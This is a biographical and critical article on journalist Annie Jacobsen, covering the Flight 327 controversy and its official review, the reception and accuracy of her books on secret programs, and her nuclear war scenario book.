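# Annie Jacobsen: career, books and public views of a national security journalist

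## How did Annie Jacobsen become a national security reporter?

Annie Jacobsen is an American journalist who writes books about war, weapons and government secrecy. Most of them are histories of secret military and intelligence programs. She builds these from interviews with retired insiders and from declassified documents, meaning government records that were once secret and that an agency has since released in whole or in part. Her two most recent books instead tell invented chains of events, one a nuclear war and the other a biological one. She also writes and produces television. Her books, by year of publication, are:

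- 2005: *Terror in the Skies: Why 9/11 Could Happen Again*, about a passenger flight she took in 2004
- 2011: *Area 51*, about the secret test site in Nevada where the United States developed spy planes from the 1950s
- 2014: *Operation Paperclip*, about the program that brought Nazi scientists to America
- 2015: *The Pentagon's Brain*, a history of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon body that funds high-risk military research; it was a finalist for the 2016 Pulitzer Prize for History, a contender that did not win
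- 2017: *Phenomena*, about government research into extrasensory perception and psychokinesis
- 2019: *Surprise, Kill, Vanish*, about the CIA's paramilitary officers
- 2021: *First Platoon*, about modern war and biometrics, the identification of people by bodily data such as fingerprints
- 2024: *Nuclear War: A Scenario*
- July 2026: *Biological War: A Scenario*

Jacobsen first came to national attention through the flight behind her book *Terror in the Skies*. Her account of it is the earliest security reporting of hers that the public record clearly shows. The *About Annie Jacobsen* page of her website leaves that book out, which is why it credits her with eight nonfiction books instead of nine.

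### Education and early work

Jacobsen graduated from St. Paul's School in New Hampshire in 1985 and from Princeton University in 1989. At Princeton, according to her Daily Beast contributor profile, she wrote with the novelists Joyce Carol Oates and Paul Auster, studied Greek and captained the women's ice hockey team.

Her published profiles give no dated job between 1989 and 2004, and what is known of her work in those years doesn't suggest that she specialized in security. Her British publisher's profile, Weidenfeld & Nicolson's *Annie Jacobsen*, mentions work for the National Review and The Dallas Morning News but gives no dates, so some or all of it may have come later. By the summer of 2004 she was writing for WomensWallStreet, a finance and lifestyle website, and had just been to India to research a magazine article.

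### Northwest Flight 327

On June 29, 2004, Jacobsen flew from Detroit to Los Angeles on Northwest Airlines Flight 327 with her husband and their four-year-old son. *Terror in the Skies, Again?*, her account of the trip, begins at the gate, where six Middle Eastern men were waiting to board. One limped and wore an orthopedic shoe, two carried flat instrument cases, and one, in a yellow T-shirt, held a McDonald's bag. Eight more men boarded separately, and she watched most of the 14 exchange glances and nods across the cabin.

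After takeoff, the man in the yellow shirt took the full bag into a lavatory, came out with it nearly empty and gave two of the others a thumbs-up. Men used the lavatories one after another and stood in twos and threes at the back. Another man, in a dark suit and sunglasses, stood close to the cockpit door. Jacobsen's husband went forward to speak to a flight attendant, who said the crew was worried too. The attendant later whispered to him that armed, plainclothes federal air marshals were aboard, and asked him to write down a description of the man in the yellow shirt. Jacobsen wrote that as the plane came in to land, seven of the men stood up in unison and went to the lavatories. The last one out drew a finger across his neck and mouthed "No."

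Federal agents and police met the plane, and the couple gave sworn statements. The next day Jacobsen looked for news of the incident and found none, but she found an article from that February by Jason Burke of the London Observer. Burke reported that militants were making "dry runs" on airliners, rehearsing how to carry bomb parts aboard separately and assemble them in flight. Then Dave Adams, the air marshals' spokesman, called her. He told her that the men were musicians on their way to play at a casino and that the checks on them had turned up nothing.

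She printed his answer and then cast doubt on it. She wrote that readers could decide for themselves whether the men were musicians, but asked, if 19 terrorists could learn to fly, "couldn't 14 terrorists learn to play instruments?" She also argued that rules against discrimination kept airlines from screening such groups, relying on a column by Ann Coulter and a remark by a member of the 9/11 Commission. The article combined an eyewitness account with an insinuation about who the men were, and much of the later dispute came from people accepting or rejecting both together.

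WomensWallStreet posted the piece on July 12, 2004. The site was soon getting 100 times its normal traffic, according to *It started as a routine flight from Detroit…* (2004), a Guardian report carried by South Africa's Mail & Guardian. Jacobsen went on television, and members of Congress asked Homeland Security and the FBI to brief their staffs. Officials confirmed her description of the flight and of the scene at the gate but insisted that none of the men had posed a threat, Miller (2004) reported for the Associated Press.

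Clinton Taylor, a writer for conservative magazines, soon identified the men as the backing band of Nour Mehana, a Syrian pop star. In The American Spectator's *Rashomon in the Skies*, Taylor reported the account of the band's promoter, Elie Harfouche, who said that one musician had taken a McDonald's bag to the lavatory to throw it away, found that it would not fit in the bin and handed it to a flight attendant. Harfouche denied that anyone had stood up during the landing. But his former business partner thought the band might well have been rowdy, and she did not find Jacobsen's account implausible. The harshest critic, the airline pilot Patrick Smith, wrote in Salon's *Ask the pilot* (2004) that Jacobsen was sticking to the dry-run theory "in defiance of all obtainable facts."

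Jacobsen wrote 13 more articles about the flight and testified to the House Judiciary Committee. Anne Morse's *Could It Happen Again?*, a friendly review first published by National Review Online, reports that she received more than 5,000 e-mails, about 250 of them from pilots, flight attendants and other airport workers. Several described similar incidents. Gary Boettcher, who led a coalition of pilots' associations, told her that terrorists were "probing us all the time."

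Jacobsen's 14 WomensWallStreet articles became the basis of *Terror in the Skies*, which Spence Publishing released in September 2005. She added interviews with air marshals and FBI agents, along with some confidential government correspondence, and argued that fear of profiling lawsuits had left the airlines open to another attack. A reviewer for the site Curled Up gave the book three stars out of five and considered it essentially "a padded article." The e-mails from airline workers are good evidence that flight crews were anxious, but much weaker evidence of organized probing. A Homeland Security spokesman told Miller that the government had checked and resolved every such report and found no sign of organized probing.

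### What the inspector general found

The press coverage led the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to audit the government's handling of the flight. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Department's Handling of Suspicious Passengers Aboard Northwest Flight 327* (2006) is dated March 30, 2006, but at first the department released only a three-page summary. The Washington Times filed a Freedom of Information Act request in April 2006. The department released the full text, with parts blacked out, in May 2007, The Washington Times (2007) reported.

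The auditors mostly confirmed Jacobsen's account of how the men behaved. They recorded the McDonald's bag, the thumbs-up, the throat-slashing gesture and the long stays in the lavatories, and added that one man had rushed toward the cockpit before turning into the first-class lavatory. An air marshal had also noticed six of the men before boarding, because they arrived together and then acted like strangers. Flight attendants first alerted the marshals 20 minutes after takeoff. This contradicts what officials told reporters in 2004, when one of them attributed the whole alarm to a worried passenger and said that neither the crew nor the marshals had shared it.

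The auditors contradicted some of her details. They counted 13 men, not 14, and their seating diagram puts all of them in row 17 or farther back, so the man in sunglasses in seat 1A was apparently not one of the group. What happened during the landing is still disputed. The auditors reported that several men stood up when the seat belt sign came on. Adams had told Joe Sharkey of The New York Times that they were already standing, as quoted in *Annie Jacobsen's fantasy terrorists*, a hostile post on the Antiwar.com blog.

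The auditors also interviewed a lopsided set of witnesses. The six passengers they spoke to were a freelance writer, her husband and four people who had contacted her. They also interviewed the crew and the air marshals but not the musicians, as the Washington Examiner noted in *Report about suspicious flight remains classified*.

The group consisted of 12 Syrian musicians and their Lebanese-born promoter, who were on their way to a concert near San Diego. Searches of the lavatory and the plane turned up nothing. Homeland Security and the FBI both investigated and found no link to terrorism. The only oddity was that the promoter had been among eight passengers whose seat-switching and constant requests had worried the crew of a Frontier Airlines flight in January 2004.

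The auditors were much harder on the government than on the band:

- Officers at the airport interviewed only two of the 13 men, and the promoter translated for the second.
- One air marshal saw that the visas had expired but did not ask for a check, and nobody called in the immigration authorities that day.
- No agency told the department's operations center, which logged the flight only on July 26, after a newspaper article and an inquiry from the White House.
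- The air marshals and the FBI ran separate investigations that they sometimes failed to coordinate.
- The marshals had no effective way to communicate during the flight.

The FBI opened its own investigation on July 19, after Jacobsen published her article and appeared on television. The audit probably would not have happened without her either.

Two later assessments of the episode seem to conflict but address different questions. Snopes, the fact-checking site, correctly rated "false" the claim that the men "were proved to be terrorists" rehearsing a bombing. That rating leaves open whether they behaved strangely or whether officials blundered. The Washington Times correctly treated the auditors' report as confirmation of security flaws, but its story also quoted current and former air marshals who called the flight an obvious dry run. The trade site that reprinted the story used the headline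 *Report Confirms Terror Dry Run; Government Handling Hit*, although the auditors had not confirmed a dry run.

Two details in that story are still repeated about the musicians, and both need correcting. The first is that they were traveling on expired visas. The visas did expire 19 days before the flight, on June 10, but the band's sponsor signed a request for an extension that same day. The immigration service received it on June 14 and approved it on July 6. The service's rule required the request to arrive by the day the visas expired, yet the service told the auditors that it counted as filed in time. The Washington Times (2004) reported in late July that Homeland Security had reversed itself and declared all the men legally present. "Expired visas" is therefore accurate, but "in the country illegally" goes further than the auditors' report.

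The second detail is more damaging and less accurate. The Washington Times reported that a check of the FBI's National Crime Information Center, an index of criminal records, had produced "positive hits" for eight of the Syrians. The FBI check came back clear on the day of the flight. The hits came from the Interagency Border Inspection System, which immigration officers had searched on June 18 while handling the extension. The officers resolved all eight after finding nothing else against the men, and the unredacted text does not explain what triggered the hits.

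### The Los Angeles Times Magazine and Area 51

Jacobsen was a contributing editor of the Los Angeles Times Magazine from 2009 to 2012 and wrote "Backstory," a weekly column on the newspaper's website. At the very start of that period, in the spring of 2009, she wrote a two-part series on Area 51 that set the course of her career. The first part was probably "What Plane?", which ran in the March issue and featured Edward Lovick, a 90-year-old physicist who had spent three decades testing how aircraft show up on radar. The second, "The Road to Area 51," added four more veterans of the base: its commander in the 1960s, a CIA test pilot, a special-projects engineer and a man who had looked after the fuel.

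They could talk because the CIA had begun declassifying OXCART in 2007. OXCART was the program behind the A-12, a Lockheed spy plane that flew at three times the speed of sound and that the agency had tested at the base. "We couldn't have told you any of this a year ago," the former commander, Hugh Slater, told her over lunch. The declassification didn't cover the base itself, and in 2009 the government was still removing the name Area 51 from documents it had declassified decades earlier.

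This gave a reporter an unusual opening, because the official files were patchy and the few surviving people who could fill the gaps were suddenly free to speak. Kenneth Collins, the test pilot, described ejecting from an A-12 over Utah in 1963 and warning off three men in a pickup truck by telling them that the plane carried a nuclear weapon. He said the CIA passed the crash off as that of an ordinary Air Force jet and later questioned him under a truth drug. Slater offered the program's test flights as an explanation for flying saucer sightings. The program made 2,850 test flights from the base while he was in charge, and airline pilots who glimpsed a wide, silvery aircraft passing at more than 2,000 miles an hour reported UFOs. Much of this rests on old men's memories of events more than 40 years earlier, and Jacobsen mostly retold it without presenting documents alongside it.

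The author's note under the article still described her as the reporter who "broke the story on terrorists probing commercial airliners," nearly two years after the release of a report that had found no terrorists on her flight. When her book on the base came out in 2011, *Roswell that ends well*, a review in The Space Review, argued that the Flight 327 story should have made people wary from the start.

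The series was one of the magazine's most read, according to Weidenfeld & Nicolson, and it grew into that book, *Area 51*. It also gave Jacobsen the kind of source she has relied on ever since. In the 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War, Intelligence Operations, and Conspiracy Realities*, she said she had spent her career "interviewing men in their 80s and 90s," defense officials who see their work differently than they did when they were young.

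## What did her histories of secret programs report, and how well do they hold up?

Much of the new material in the five histories Jacobsen published between 2011 and 2019 comes from interviews with such men. She talks to them at length, sometimes for months, and uses their accounts alongside declassified documents. In a March 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Annie Jacobsen*, she said that when someone tells her a story, she looks for the operation in the National Archives and interviews other people who were there. She also said that she is careful to write "so-and-so said" when a statement comes from one person, and that every book has about 100 pages of notes.

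The method can recover things that nobody wrote down. For *Area 51* she interviewed 74 people, 32 of whom had lived and worked at the base, according to Fresh Air's *Area 51 'Uncensored'* (2011), her NPR interview about the book. Publicity text carried by Skeptic put the ages of 19 men who had served there at 75 to 92, so a reporter who started ten years later would have missed many of them. She gained access partly by luck. The Week traced the project to a family dinner where she sat near a distant in-law.

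After that, each source referred her to the next. Referrals build trust, but they also lead to a circle of old colleagues who have been telling one another stories for decades. Secrecy rules had kept each man to his own part of the work, so a second witness often couldn't confirm what the first said. Many also had a stake in what she wrote. Several belonged to Roadrunners Internationale, the base's alumni association, and wanted someone to record their achievements.

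The CIA also set limits when Jacobsen interviewed Albert "Bud" Wheelon, the first head of its science and technology directorate. A CIA liaison told her that Wheelon would discuss spy planes and satellites but that she could not ask about the Kennedy assassination, and she didn't. In 2025 she said on Conversations with Tyler that after the assassination Allen Dulles, "then director of CIA," had taken Wheelon and four others down to a basement, and that they came up pale-faced. But Dulles had left the agency in 1961, and John McCone was running it when Kennedy died. She may have confused the names in conversation, but Dulles's role is central to the anecdote.

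### *Area 51*: the spy planes

Most of *Area 51* (2011) is about the U-2, which flew at up to 70,000 feet, and its faster successor at the base, the OXCART program's A-12. Jacobsen also covers nearby nuclear tests, including Project 57. In that test, on April 24, 1957, engineers blew up a warhead with its own high explosive to study how plutonium would contaminate the ground. She told Fresh Air that nobody cleaned up the site until the 1980s, and argued that experts therefore had no experience to draw on when an American bomber accident scattered plutonium over Palomares, Spain, in 1966.

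General reviewers liked this part of the book. In The New York Times, Janet Maslin's *BOOKS OF THE TIMES ‘Area 51’* called it "much more levelheaded" than science fiction, and Mother Jones' *Area 51 and Roswell* (2011) found much of it a "sane, grounded history." Scott Martelle's *Book review* in the Los Angeles Times, whose magazine had run her original articles, was also favorable, although he thought people might remember the book for launching "yet another conspiracy theory." Kirkus Reviews (2011) praised the writing but warned that her reporting would be hard to double-check.

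Specialists did check it, and they were much less impressed. Robert Norris, a biographer of the general who ran the atomic bomb project, and Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of the CIA's science directorate, published the most detailed critique. Norris and Richelson, in *Review of Annie Jacobsen's "Area 51"* (2011), credited her interviews with describing life at the base "in more detail than anyone has done previously," and singled out the pilot Kenneth Collins's account of his crash. Otherwise they thought she had added little. The aviation historian Peter Merlin counted 35 errors for Popular Mechanics' *What Really Happened in Area 51?* (2011). The mistakes that these critics found include the following:

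- Jacobsen makes Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's science adviser, the head of the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves ran it. She repeated the mistake on Fresh Air.
- She writes that by 1960 the CIA knew that Soviet satellites had photographed the base. The Soviet Union only began experimenting with photographic satellites in 1962.
- She presents Project 57 as the first test of its kind. The Department of Energy lists four similar ones in 1955 and 1956.
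- She writes that the government has never admitted that the base exists. Defense Secretary William Perry talked about it at a filmed news conference in 1996, and the Atomic Energy Commission announced its construction in a 1955 press release.
- She dates the declassification of OXCART to 2007. Historians already had plenty of declassified records on the program by then, and what the CIA released that year was a new monograph.

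The satellite error came from a source's bad memory. The source recalled that satellites "passed overhead often" in late 1959, but Norris and Richelson found that only two Soviet satellites were in orbit then, one of which never came within 12,000 miles of Earth. Dreamland Resort's *Factual errors in Jacobsen's book*, a chapter-by-chapter list on a site for Area 51 enthusiasts, describes a similar case. Jacobsen's account of the first scouting trip to the base apparently follows a memoir that the CIA's Richard Bissell wrote shortly before he died. A log that the Lockheed designer Kelly Johnson kept in 1955 contradicts her version.

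Norris and Richelson make an error of their own when they treat the SR-71 as another name for the OXCART plane, when it was a later Air Force model. They also thanked two other hostile reviewers, Richard Rhodes and Dwayne Day, for commenting on their draft, so the three reviews are not fully independent. But they list many errors in *Area 51*, and these are easy to look up. The book is a good source on what it was like to work at the base, but a poor one for dates, job titles and technical claims.

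### *Area 51*: the Roswell chapter

In July 1947 a rancher found metallic debris northwest of Roswell, New Mexico. The local Army airfield announced it had recovered a flying disc, but officers then said the debris was from a weather balloon. In her second-to-last chapter, Jacobsen offers a different explanation from an unnamed retired EG&G engineer, whose company was a contractor on the nuclear tests.

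According to the engineer, Joseph Stalin had noticed that Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* frightened Americans, and decided to stage an alien landing. He sent over a disc built with German know-how and crewed by children about 13 years old, whom the Auschwitz doctor Josef Mengele had altered to have huge heads and eyes. The disc crashed, and two of the children survived in a coma. In 1951 the wreckage and the crew went to the Nevada desert, where the engineer and four colleagues studied them. The engineer said that President Truman kept quiet because "we were doing the same thing," and that the American experiments on people continued until at least the 1980s.

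This is a single-source claim, resting on one person's word without a document or a second witness. Jacobsen's documents concern other matters. A 300-page Army intelligence file shows agents searching Europe for Walter and Reimar Horten, German designers of all-wing aircraft, to find out whether they had built a flying disc. Memos by Walter Bedell Smith, CIA director in the early 1950s, show that he worried the Soviets might use a UFO panic to overwhelm America's air defenses. Officials clearly took both possibilities seriously. But when Terry Gross, the host of Fresh Air, asked what tied the Hortens to the crash in New Mexico, Jacobsen said the link came "from a source."

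Mengele's part in the story does not fit his known movements. Popular Mechanics, drawing on his biographer Gerald Posner, placed him at Auschwitz from May 1943 to January 1945, then in retreat, then in American custody for several weeks. After that he lived in Bavaria, at first as a farmhand, until he left for South America in 1949. Gross objected on air that a 13-year-old in 1947 would have been born in 1934, long before Mengele could have started. Jacobsen replied that the children might have had surgery instead, and that Mengele "disappeared for a while" after Auschwitz. She conceded that her source knew this part only secondhand.

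There is also evidence against her account of the disc. David Myhra, who wrote four books about the Hortens and spent several weeks with Reimar in Argentina, told Popular Mechanics that the brothers never designed a circular aircraft. Jacobsen had spoken to him several times while writing the book. Merlin also presented an aerial photograph from October 1952 that shows only an abandoned wartime airstrip in the area. This is weaker evidence because Jacobsen puts the engineers' facility 16 miles from Groom Lake, the site of the later base.

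Jacobsen never mentions a much simpler explanation. The U.S. Air Force searched its records on behalf of the General Accounting Office and in 1994 traced the debris to Project MOGUL, a secret attempt to detect Soviet nuclear tests with sensors on high-altitude balloons. The balloon trains were more than 600 feet long, and the Air Force concluded that the debris came from one launched nearby on June 4, 1947. A second report attributed the stories of alien bodies to test dummies dropped from balloons. That explanation is less convincing, since the dummy flights ran from 1954 to 1959 and witnesses would have had to misdate what they saw by at least seven years. The balloon still accounts for the debris, and Jacobsen needed to rule it out before proposing a stranger explanation.

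Jacobsen defended the source on Fresh Air. She said she had spent hundreds of hours with him, examined his military and medical records, and checked every other fact he gave her. He had a top-secret clearance and, she said, "absolutely nothing to gain." This is good evidence that he had access to secrets, but it does little to show that his story is true. Rhodes, a historian of the atomic bomb, wrote in The Washington Post in June 2011 that the man's claims had all appeared before in books and documents about Roswell and UFOs. He judged Jacobsen "at a minimum extraordinarily gullible or journalistically incompetent."

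Bill Weir of ABC's Nightline met Jacobsen's source, an engineer, off camera and found him confused. The man's story also differed from Jacobsen's account, and he apparently said he had told it "to help Annie's book," Day wrote in The Space Review. Day suggested that the story might derive from a 1956 science fiction story by James Blish, in which a crashed "spaceship" turns out to be a Soviet craft flown by a little girl, but there is no evidence that the engineer read it.

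Jacobsen told Popular Mechanics that she stood by everything she had written. But she said her source's account was "true, to him," and pointed out that she had raised the possibility in her endnotes that someone had misinformed him. Several of the veterans she had interviewed were angry. T.D. Barnes, the president of the Roadrunners, had admired her research, but the finished book "horrified" him and he regretted introducing her to some of her sources.

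In March 2024 she named the engineer to Fridman as Al O'Donnell, who by her account had armed, wired and fired 186 nuclear weapons. She said he had given her permission to identify him and had confirmed the story to his family after the book came out. UNLV Special Collections and Archives' *O'Donnell, Alfred Joseph, Jr., 1922-2015* confirms that he opened EG&G's Las Vegas laboratory and did final checks on nuclear bombs. His birth date, November 8, 1922, fits the 88-year-old whom Norris and Richelson described.

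Because O'Donnell has been named, Jacobsen's story can be compared with his other statements, and they don't support it. In a 1999 profile in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, he recalled his boss asking him in 1952 to set up the Las Vegas office. The reporter added that O'Donnell "had yet to see the American West." Jacobsen has him examining the wreckage in Nevada in 1951. He might have given a false date to protect a secret, but his public account still wouldn't support her story.

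Jacobsen has also become more definite about Stalin's interest in *The War of the Worlds*. In 2011 she attributed the claim to her source, but in 2024 she told Fridman, "We know that from declassified documents." Norris and Richelson had pointed out that no reputable source shows that Stalin even knew of the broadcast.

The Roswell claim therefore fails as history. O'Donnell was a real insider and probably did tell Jacobsen this, but only his word supports the craft or its crew, and the parts that others could check are mostly wrong or very unlikely. Jacobsen still defended the claim in 2025, saying on Conversations with Tyler that O'Donnell had stood by his account until he died.

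### *Operation Paperclip*

*Operation Paperclip* (2014) is much better supported, mainly because its subject is so well documented. After the Second World War, the United States recruited more than 1,600 German scientists and engineers, and officials played down or hid the Nazi records of many of them. Jacobsen follows 21 of these men, including the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and Otto Ambros, a chemist whom a Nuremberg court convicted over slave labor at Auschwitz and who later advised American companies.

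Newspapers had reported on the program as early as 1946, and Tom Bower and Linda Hunt had published critical histories of it in 1987 and 1991. Jacobsen added interviews with the scientists' families, the families' papers, and federal records she obtained through Freedom of Information Act requests. Because she could work from trial transcripts, interrogation reports and personnel dossiers, she depended much less on anyone's memory.

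*Operation Paperclip* got better reviews than *Area 51*. Jay Watkins, writing for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence in September 2014, called it "perhaps the most comprehensive, up-to-date narrative available to the general public." His praise carries some weight, since the CIA had no obvious reason to welcome a critical account of the recruitment of Nazis. Publishers Weekly's *Books by Annie Jacobsen and Complete Book Reviews* calls *Area 51* a "wildly inconsistent exposé" but *Operation Paperclip* "perhaps her most important work to date."

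### *The Pentagon's Brain*

*The Pentagon's Brain* (2015) is a history of DARPA, which the Eisenhower administration created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Jacobsen starts with the hydrogen bomb and the scientists who advised the Pentagon on it. She then covers the agency's work in Vietnam, where it tested chemical defoliants and helped develop a barrier of electronic sensors. She also describes the computer network that grew into the internet. The later chapters cover brain research, surveillance after the September 11 attacks, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

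The book was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize in history, and its citation called it "a brilliantly researched account of a small but powerful secret government agency." T.J. Stiles won that year for *Custer's Trials*, a biography of George Armstrong Custer. Some outlets wrongly call Jacobsen a winner. Geoff Bennett introduced her as a "Pulitzer Prize-winning investigative journalist" when he interviewed her for PBS in August 2026.

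The obvious comparison for Jacobsen's DARPA history is *The Imagineers of War* (2017), a history of the same agency by the defense journalist Sharon Weinberger. Both books draw on interviews and declassified records, and both treat Vietnam as central. Jacobsen is more interested in what the weapons can do and where they might lead, while Weinberger concentrates on how the agency made decisions. Weinberger gives a large role to William Godel, the intelligence official who shaped its counterinsurgency work. She argues that DARPA achieved most when it tackled large strategic problems, and that it later narrowed to producing clever technology with less influence on how wars turn out. Jacobsen's book is a livelier introduction, but Weinberger's explains more about why projects failed.

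### *Phenomena*

In *Phenomena* (2017), Jacobsen traces the money the CIA and the military spent on psychics. She visited Uri Geller, an Israeli performer the CIA had tested, at his home outside London and again in Israel. She told Conversations with Tyler that she had seen things she could not explain, but nobody could repeat them on demand, "and so it's not science." She thinks the CIA spent years trying to prove that psychic powers worked, while the Defense Department wrongly assumed it could use them.

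That conclusion is sensible, but in the same interview she said she was "almost certain" that the government still employs psychics, and gave no evidence. The best-known program, Stargate, ended in 1995 after a CIA-commissioned evaluation found that its results had never guided an intelligence operation.

### *Surprise, Kill, Vanish*

*Surprise, Kill, Vanish* (2019) covers the CIA's paramilitary officers and the agency's role in assassinations. The main character is Billy Waugh, a Special Forces veteran who worked for the agency into old age. Jacobsen also interviewed John Rizzo, the CIA lawyer who helped give the agency's operations legal cover. He explained how a president can authorize killings that an executive order appears to forbid.

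Documents can confirm very little of this. Jacobsen told Fridman that Waugh tracked Imad Mughniyeh, Hezbollah's operations chief, to Saudi Arabia around 2005 and photographed him from inside a dumpster. By this account, the pictures led to the car bombing that killed Mughniyeh in Damascus. American newspapers reported in 2015 that the CIA and Israel's Mossad had carried out the killing together, but Jacobsen made clear that the dumpster story is "according to Billy Waugh." She also overstated how new her material was. She told Fridman that Title 50, the part of US law that governs CIA covert action, "was not really discussed" before she wrote about it. Leon Panetta, then the CIA director, had publicly called the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden a Title 50 operation within days of it, and legal scholars had been arguing over the subject for years.

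J.R. Seeger, a retired CIA case officer, reviewed the book for the agency's journal. He described Jacobsen as a good writer and "an excellent researcher," but did not find "anything resembling the detail required to understand the nuance of covert action." Kai Bird, a biographer who has written about the CIA's work in the Middle East, was harsher in The Washington Post. He called the book "sycophantic" toward the paramilitaries and said Jacobsen misread some of her sources. He also found basic errors, including the wrong rank and branch of service for John F. Kennedy, who had been a Navy lieutenant.

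Bird's complaint about sycophancy is hard to dismiss because Jacobsen was close to Waugh, her main character. She told Conversations with Tyler that he became a friend after the book was published, but she also described traveling to Hanoi with him when he was "87 and a half." Waugh was born in December 1929, so that trip took place in 2017, two years before publication.

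## How did she move from histories to television and war scenarios?

Jacobsen was already working in television when *Surprise, Kill, Vanish* came out in 2019. She was a producer on the first two seasons of *Tom Clancy's Jack Ryan*, Amazon's series about a CIA analyst, and Conversations with Tyler credits her with co-writing three episodes. She later worked on *Clarice*, a CBS series about the FBI agent from *The Silence of the Lambs*. Steven Spielberg's production company Amblin and the horror producer Blumhouse also bought her book *Phenomena* in 2017.

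Her first war scenario began during President Trump's "fire and fury" exchanges with North Korea, when she watched senior officers from Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs America's nuclear forces, speak freely on C-SPAN about the dangers. She told Mechanic (2024), in *An interview with Annie Jacobsen, author of 'Nuclear War'*, that she wondered what would happen if deterrence failed. The screenwriter Shane Salerno gave her the idea for the book and worked with her on the manuscript. She did many of the interviews during the pandemic, when people had more time to talk.

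The result was a scenario book, an invented chain of events built from interviews, documents and real procedures. She could use the same kind of sources as before, but she could not check them against an archive because the war had not happened.

### The film of *Nuclear War*

*Nuclear War* has not been filmed yet. Legendary Entertainment optioned it in April 2024 as a "potential reteam" with Denis Villeneuve, who directed the studio's *Dune* films, according to Deadline's *‘Dune’[s] Denis Villeneuve ‘Nuclear War*. An option reserves the right to make a film without requiring anyone to make it. JoBlo gave the price as $500,000 against $1.5 million, which normally means the author gets the smaller sum first and the rest only if production goes ahead. TheWrap's *‘Dune’ Director Denis Villeneuve Reteams With Legendary on ‘Nuclear War* reported at that stage that Villeneuve might produce, adapt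 or direct.

Villeneuve has since made a third *Dune* film and signed up for the next James Bond. The New Daily (2026) described *Nuclear War* as "in preproduction" in July 2026, which looks premature. In November Jacobsen said on the podcast Escape Hatch that Villeneuve had told her he planned to direct it after Bond (Krajewski, 2026, *Po perfekcyjnej trylogii science fiction i nowym Bondzie, ten reżyser nakręci film*). The Bond film should start shooting in 2027 and open around November 2028, so Krajewski reckoned Villeneuve could not start filming *Nuclear War* before 2029.

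Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) is a separate project from Jacobsen's book, though it is sometimes called the adaptation. Noah Oppenheim wrote the screenplay, according to the Arms Control Association's *Film Perspective*, and he told PBS that he and Bigelow wanted to restart a public conversation about nuclear weapons. In their film, a missile of unknown origin heads for Chicago, while in Jacobsen's book the missile comes from North Korea and destroys Washington. Liptak, in *Powder keg*, also treated Bigelow's film and Villeneuve's adaptation as rival productions and wrote that Bigelow was beating Villeneuve "to the punch."

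### How *Nuclear War* is built

*Nuclear War* (2024) became a bestseller and made the shortlist for Britain's Baillie Gifford Prize for nonfiction. In the prologue, a one-megaton bomb explodes above the Pentagon. Jacobsen then goes back to a secret meeting in December 1960, where American commanders settled a war plan they expected to kill 600 million people. The main story takes place on a single afternoon, in three 24-minute blocks.

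In the first block, North Korea launches a missile at Washington and then another at the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. American interceptors miss. The president has six minutes to choose a response and eventually orders a strike on North Korea with 82 warheads. Some of the missiles have to cross Russia, whose satellites overcount them. In the second block, Russia's leaders conclude that their country is under attack and launch about 1,000 warheads at the United States and Europe. In the third block, the United States fires what it has left. The exchange ends 72 minutes after the first launch. Soot from the burning cities blocks the sun for years, and about 5 billion people die, most of them from famine.

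The book mixes documented procedure with invention at every step:

| Step | Documented | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea attacks | It has long-range missiles and doesn't announce its tests | The decision to attack, for which Jacobsen gives no motive |
| The defense fails | The US has 44 interceptors, which hit about half the time in tests | Four shots and four misses |
| The president responds | Only the president can order a launch, and Ronald Reagan wrote of having six minutes | An unprepared president who orders 82 warheads |
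| Russia joins in | American land-based missiles bound for North Korea would cross Russia, whose warning satellites are unreliable | Moscow's misreading and its decision to launch |
| Famine follows | Climate and crop models of a US-Russian war give more than 5 billion deaths | The particular war that causes it |

Jacobsen took many of the details from people who had held the jobs she describes. William Perry, a former defense secretary, talked her through the choices his fictional counterpart faces. Craig Fugate, who ran the Federal Emergency Management Agency under President Obama, told her that nobody would be protecting the population after a nuclear war because everyone would be dead. A lieutenant general who had run such scenarios for NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, read the book before publication.

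The evidence is weakest for the step the plot depends on most, from a North Korean attack to a war with Russia. Jacobsen often quotes General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, who told her that "the world could end in the next couple of hours." But she had asked him about a full-scale exchange between Russia and the United States, so his answer supports the last part of her story but doesn't explain how the war would get that far.

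To fill that gap she relies on Proud Prophet, a two-week war game that the Reagan administration held in 1983. She told Mechanic it showed that a nuclear war ends in apocalypse "no matter how it begins." Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who took part, has written that the players left depressed because every version ended that way. But she says about 95 percent of the pages she has from the declassified record are blacked out. The game also dates from the Cold War, so it offers little evidence of how today's Russia would react to an American strike on North Korea.

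Her account of American policy is also too rigid. "We do not wait to absorb a nuclear blow," she told Mechanic, describing what specialists call launch on warning. The Pentagon wrote in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it keeps the ability to launch during an attack but does not rely on doing so, because its forces can survive a first strike. The two North Korean missiles in her scenario could not destroy the American submarines at sea, so a president could wait, or escape from Washington, and still retaliate. Submarines in the Pacific could also hit North Korea without sending missiles over Russia. A frightened president might still choose the worst option, but the book makes that choice look much closer to automatic than it is.

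### Cowen's questions about the odds

The economist Tyler Cowen called *Nuclear War* one of his favorite books of 2024. He interviewed Jacobsen on his show, Conversations with Tyler, in May 2025 and spent much of the interview pressing her for probabilities.

Cowen asked what the United States would do if Russia or China launched a full-scale attack by mistake and couldn't call it back. Jacobsen said retaliation was "certain," based on interviews with people who had the power to make it happen. Cowen first put the chance at about 50 percent, then settled on 60 to 70. He argued that officials would not tell an outsider that they might fail to do their jobs, and that nobody really knows what a president would decide.

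Cowen's number is a guess, but his objection is sound. Glen McDuff, a retired Los Alamos weapons engineer, had told Jacobsen that she would do better betting on Powerball than on a senior officer refusing to follow orders. His remark is evidence about the people who carry out a launch order, but the president has to give that order first, and Jacobsen's interviews can't establish what a future president would do.

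They also disagreed about whether the United States could stop a single North Korean missile. Cowen put the chance at 20 percent. Jacobsen would not give a number and said "it's all or nothing," though she mentioned that an interceptor hits about half the time in tests where the crew knows what is coming. She said several former NORAD commanders had not objected to the four misses in her scenario.

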